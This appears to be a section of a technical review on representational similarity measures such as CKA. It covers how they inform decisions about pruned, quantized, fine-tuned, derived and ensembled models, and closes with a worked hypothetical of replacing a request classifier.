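| Stitching, direct matching | Sender's activations, receiver's weights | One regression per direction | Only to measure accuracy | Regression error or share of accuracy kept | Different cues, in deep layers |
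| Invariance-aware stitching | Weights of both | Adjusted inputs and one stitch per direction | No | Agreement with the receiver | Some use of cues that neither network learned |
| Model Alignment Search | Weights of both | One rotation per model | Expected output after each exchange | Share of exchanges that work | Probably different cues that agree on the inputs |
| Congruity | Weights of both, and the components that matter | None | No, once those components are known | Score from 0 to 1 | Widely scattered variants of one network |
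| Crosscoder, L1 | Activations of both on many tokens | One dictionary per pair | No, but features need interpreting | Features with relative norms | Complete shrinkage; latent decoupling |
| Crosscoder, reserved features | Activations of both on many tokens | One dictionary per pair | No, but features need interpreting | Features assigned to one model or both | Shared concepts in reserved places; features that match no concept |

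## Adoption decisions: reported uses and a worked case

Researchers already use CKA to make practical choices about models, but mostly narrow ones, such as which layers to remove from a network. No organization in the examples described here used a CKA score to decide whether to deploy a model. In several examples, though, the researchers compared the score with the model's later performance, which gives an adopter some idea of how far to trust the score.

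### Checking compressed copies

Pruning shrinks a network by setting weights to zero or removing whole parts, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. In both cases the engineer still has the original network, so they can easily compute the CKA between it and the compressed copy.

*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports CKA and accuracy for image networks at increasing levels of pruning. With 40% of the weights removed, CKA with the original network was often still above 0.8, but accuracy had often fallen much more steeply, particularly in vision transformers. The paper presents this as a sign that a network's core structure is resilient. Another possible explanation is that CKA gives little weight to the weak components that a classifier needs, as in the deletion test on BERT. Either way, a CKA of 0.8 doesn't show that a pruned copy is still accurate.

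In *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the score did change a decision. The method prunes a network in steps, and at each step it uses CKA with the parent network to choose between removing layers and removing filters. The paper compared this with choosing at random. In both cases, pruning continued only while the network was at least as accurate as the original. Random choice gave similar accuracy but had to stop earlier, so CKA led to smaller networks. This comparison tests the score against outcomes, but random choice is a weak baseline. Comparing CKA with measuring the accuracy of both options on validation data would be more informative.

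*CALM* (2025) applies the same idea to quantized language models. It uses linear CKA with the full-precision activations as a "proxy for functional fidelity" when judging candidate quantization methods. It gives the ordinary CKA formula, computed over a batch of inputs, and for Llama models each input has four times as many activations as the model's hidden size. With a small batch, small-sample bias could therefore hide differences between the methods.

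*Beyond Output Matching* (2026) considers using CKA with the original model to guide the training of language models in the four-bit format NVFP4, and calls this use underexplored. An engineer who receives a copy trained this way should judge it by other measures, because a CKA score that training has raised is no longer independent evidence.

### Choosing a pretrained model to adapt

Someone choosing a pretrained model for a new task can train a linear probe on each candidate's activations. This measures usefulness for the task directly and usually takes little compute. Another option is to compare each candidate with a model that already does the task well, but often no such model exists. Even if one does, a candidate could represent the inputs differently and still be just as useful.

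CKA may be more helpful for deciding how much of a chosen model to keep. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) gives a procedure for models that control robots. The procedure computes the CKA between each layer and the one before it, and groups consecutive layers into a block wherever the score reaches a threshold. It keeps the first layer of each block and removes the later layers with the highest scores, up to a set number. Because these scores compare layers within one model, they can't help to choose between two models.

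### Measuring drift from a base model

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a three-billion-parameter Qwen model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce fixed answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model when its own answers are correct. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more on unrelated benchmarks.

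The representations showed the same difference as the benchmarks. The measure was CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. On random paragraphs from Wikipedia, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 with the base model and the supervised ones scored 0.56. However, a comparison of two training methods is weak evidence that the score predicts forgetting in general.

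Shenfeld and colleagues looked for predictors more systematically in a small network. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. With about 500 runs for each training method, they fitted a curve relating forgetting to each of several quantities:

| Change from the base model | Share of variance in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
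|---|---|
| KL divergence of outputs on the new task | 0.96 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Distance between weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The activation distances were simple neuron-by-neuron differences, so CKA might have done better. Even so, an engineer worried about forgetting has good reason to start with the outputs, because KL divergence can be computed without access to hidden layers and, here, without data from the old tasks. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

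Drift can also be confined to part of the input. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared fine-tuned translation models with their common base. For models translating from English into Indian languages, CKA over the translated words fell to between 0.15 and 0.27 at layer 36 for several languages. CKA over the English words was still moderate at the two preceding layers. Between fine-tuned models, CKA at layer 36 was often above 0.95 for the English words but sometimes below 0.20 for the translations. A single score over all the words would have hidden this difference. The low scores don't necessarily indicate a fault, since these models have learned to write different languages.

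A laboratory that compares successive snapshots of a model before release has the same problem interpreting the results. CKA could show when in training the representations changed most, but not whether the change improved the model. Feature-level comparison, which Anthropic has tried, at least helps the laboratory decide what to test.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

A buyer may want to know whether a supplier trained a model from scratch or adapted someone else's, because the original model's licence may still apply. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using CKA to check this. They ran Llama-2-7b and other models on 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average CKA of 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222.

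Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found no such gap in newer models. They followed the same procedure with the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and several versions of Qwen. They counted the seven base–instruct pairs as related and the other 84 pairs as unrelated.

| Test | Average score, related models | Average score, unrelated models |
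|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary CKA | 0.997 | 0.222 |
| Tang and colleagues, ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

The ranges for related and unrelated models overlapped even after debiasing. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b had a CKA of 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, which counts as unrelated. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights of the seven base models with random ones, the average debiased score across layers fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for some of the similarity between unrelated models, and their architecture and the inputs probably account for much of the rest.

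CKA may distinguish related from unrelated models better when it compares features more distinctive than a layer's activations. *AttnDiff* (2026) applies it to fingerprints taken from the differences in a model's attention patterns between paired prompts. The average score was 0.99 for 11 related models and 0.16 for 8 unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues instead propose comparing how strongly each successive layer changes the representation, and report that this reliably separates related from unrelated models.

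The researchers knew where each model came from, so they could check the test results against the right answer. The scores were not used to decide a real dispute. For an adopter, the most useful result may be the range of scores for unrelated models, because a CKA of 0.7 between an incumbent language model and a candidate could be no higher than the score for any two recent models.

### Dissimilar models for an ensemble

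An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which helps most when the models make different errors. In *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024) trained an ensemble's members to have low CKA with one another. Penalizing CKA directly works poorly when two networks are nearly identical, because CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the slope of a cosine is close to zero at small angles. They therefore penalized an inverse power of the angle, $(\arccos \mathrm{CKA})^{-s}$, which grows rapidly as the angle shrinks.

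The test measured how well the ensemble's uncertainty distinguished images like those in its training data from photographs of house numbers, which it was not trained on. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks | Accuracy | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 96.34% | 96.18 |
| CIFAR-10, with the CKA penalty | 96.23% | 96.71 |
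| TinyImageNet, ordinary training | 62.95% | 89.81 |
| TinyImageNet, with the CKA penalty | 63.10% | 92.65 |

The gains were modest and accuracy barely changed. On TinyImageNet, the CKA penalty made the ensemble's confidence slightly less accurate. Adding artificial outliers to the training raised detection above 99 on both datasets, but this version also trained the networks to be unsure about those outliers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the CKA penalty alone.

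This experiment measured outcomes, but it used CKA to train new networks rather than to pick from finished ones. Someone with finished models and labelled data can count the errors each pair shares, which is more direct evidence of whether an ensemble will help.

### Models that work together

Similarity might also matter when a candidate has to work alongside other models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 23 open-weight language models from eight families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Including each model paired with itself, they make 276 pairs. The researchers measured linear CKA at the last token of each text and averaged it over all combinations of layers. They had every pair play four games that reward cooperation:

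- Word guessing. One player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the word.
- Public goods. Each dollar a player puts into a pot grows to $1.30, which the two players split. Contributing costs the giver 35 cents but leaves the pair 30 cents better off.
- Dividing a dollar. Both players make a demand, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than a dollar.
- Beauty contest. Each player tries to name two thirds of the average of both players' numbers.

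More similar pairs did better in all four. In word guessing, the fitted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. The effect was smallest in the beauty contest, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose zero, which leaves less room for similarity to matter.

The pairs also brainstormed together, then wrote stories, biographies and haiku and listed the benefits of a vacation. Pairs of more similar models produced fewer distinct responses, and each model's responses stayed closer to what it would have written alone. Response quality showed no clear trend with similarity.

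A model that is good at cooperating would raise the results of every pair it belongs to, so the 276 pairs aren't independent. Potter and colleagues allowed for this with the regression

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \mathrm{CKA}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the result for models $i$ and $j$, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ absorb whatever each model contributes regardless of its partner. They also checked several other explanations. The effects survived controls for the gap between the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also survived controls for whether the two were the same model, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. When the researchers controlled for how differently the two players chose, similarity still predicted results in the public goods and dollar games, but not in the beauty contest.

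These controls are fairly thorough, but they can't cover everything that makes two models similar, such as overlap in their training data. The study also didn't test whether choosing partners by CKA improves a system. The lowest score, 0.106, is a reason for some caution about the scores, because it belonged to two Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Such a low score is odd for models from one family and may reflect a few very large activations.

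### Predicting which inputs models disagree about

A score for a whole dataset doesn't show which inputs two models represent differently. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on each image by averaging the neighbour overlap between one model and each of several others. They then trained a small network to predict this average from the first model's activations alone. For three well-known vision models, using 50 neighbours, predicted and measured agreement correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 on new ImageNet images. The correlation fell to between 0.41 and 0.66 on nine other datasets, and to 0.39 on images with heavy noise. An adopter would most want these predictions for unfamiliar inputs, but they are less reliable there.

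Disagreement was only weakly related to errors. For each of the nine datasets, Ma and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one model's activations and checked whether its predicted probabilities were further off for images with more disagreement. The average Kendall correlation was 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. A correlation of 0.21 means that, of two images, the one with more predicted disagreement has the larger error about 60% of the time.

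An engineer who has both the incumbent and the candidate can compute the overlap for each input directly, without the predictor. Sorting unlabelled requests by overlap takes little compute and helps the engineer choose which to read first. Sorting them by whether the two models give different answers takes even less compute and is more relevant.

### Why thresholds do not carry over between implementations

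Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code for five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA it contained. The versions differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the form of the final score, and they gave widely varying scores on the same pair of datasets.

The form of the score is the easiest difference to correct. Some packages report angular CKA, which converts a CKA of 0.90 to 0.71 and a CKA of 0.83 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 means identical. With a cutoff of 0.8, both models would pass under CKA and fail under angular CKA.

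The estimator and the kernel are harder to correct for. Tang and colleagues compared two unrelated tables of random numbers with 200 inputs and 8,192 columns, and got 0.976 from the ordinary estimator and 0.001 from the debiased one. For the unrelated language models in their test, the two estimators' averages differed by only 0.07, so no fixed correction could cover both cases. Cloos and colleagues plotted versions of CKA against each other over many datasets and found no simple conversion between them.

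*REEF* treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of unrelated models, but all 84 unrelated pairs in the later study scored above 0.5 with the ordinary estimator. The main difference was probably the choice of models, so a threshold can fail even when the code is the same. An engineer should compute the reference scores and the candidate's score with the same code, layers and inputs, and record which ones were used.

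### A hypothetical replacement

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customer requests and has trained a candidate of the same design on newer data. The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer retrains the incumbent ten times with different seeds and computes the CKA between every pair of retrained models. The $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ seed pairs have a mean CKA of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The candidate's CKA with the incumbent is 0.83.

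The candidate's score is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. If seed-pair scores were normally distributed, about one pair in 4,300 would score this low.

That figure implies too much certainty, partly because the 45 pairs come from only ten models. If one model is unusual, it lowers nine of the scores at once. If all the variation came from the individual models, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.009, while treating the pairs as independent gives 0.003. Retraining the model more times helps. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of small language models, used 30 seeds for each training condition, which gives 435 pairs.

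The incumbent might also be unusual, so the engineer should compare it with each of the ten retrained models. This gives ten scores that, like the candidate's, involve the incumbent. If the candidate were just another retraining, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it would come last one time in eleven, or 9% of the time. Without assuming a normal distribution, the engineer can't get stronger evidence than that from ten retrainings, and would need 19 to reach 5%.

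If the ten scores range from 0.87 to 0.93, then 0.83 is well below that range, and we can reasonably conclude that the candidate differs from the incumbent by more than a change of seed would explain. The new training data may be the only reason. Retraining the incumbent's design on different samples of the old data would show how much difference to expect from new data of the same kind.

The engineer then runs both models on 10,000 labelled requests. Each makes 500 errors, and 300 of these are errors on the same requests.

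| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Incumbent wrong | 200 | 300 |

Both models are 95% accurate. Switching would fix 200 requests and break 200 others, so the estimated difference in accuracy is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

Even if one model had been better, the CKA of 0.83 couldn't have shown which, because CKA uses no labels and is the same whichever model comes first. Suppose that switching from the first model to the second fixed 300 requests and broke 100. Switching back would fix 100 and break 300, but the CKA would be 0.83 in both cases.

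The score also doesn't show which requests would get different results. It is a single number for all 10,000 requests, and it stays the same if they are reordered in the same way for both models. Suppose that 400 of the requests concern cancelled contracts, and that these include 120 of the 200 newly broken requests but none of the fixed ones. Accuracy on cancellations would fall by 30 percentage points, while accuracy on everything else would rise by 1.25 points. If the changes were spread evenly over all kinds of request, no group would lose accuracy. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, and either could occur with a CKA of 0.83.

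Several tests should follow, starting with the cheapest:

1. Check the score itself. The engineer can recompute it with the debiased formula, without the largest principal component, and with linear regression in both directions. If only one of these comes out low, the cause may be a few extreme inputs or a single strong direction.
2. Count the requests that each retrained model fixes and breaks relative to the incumbent. If retraining alone typically breaks 180, the candidate's 200 are nothing special, whatever its CKA.
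3. Read the 400 requests that only one model got right, and sort them by topic, language, length and customer. A newly broken request may cost more than a fixed one saves, because staff already know the incumbent's failures and have ways around them.
4. Run both models on a large sample of recent unlabelled requests, and label only those where the answers differ. Where both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so these requests don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the labelled set, this would have meant labelling between 400 and 700 requests instead of 10,000, depending on how often the models gave different wrong answers.
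5. Write test cases for shortcuts that the newer data might have encouraged, as the designers of HANS did for word overlap. If nobody has a good guess about what to test, a crosscoder may suggest some features to try.
6. Run the candidate alongside the incumbent on live requests without acting on its answers, and check the disagreements for a few weeks.

The second and third tests would be worth running even if the CKA had been 0.90, because a candidate with a normal score could still fail on 200 requests that the current model handles correctly. The low score is mainly a further reason to run the last three tests, which cost more and cover requests outside the test set. If they reveal no group of requests on which the candidate does much worse, the company can choose between the two models on cost and speed.
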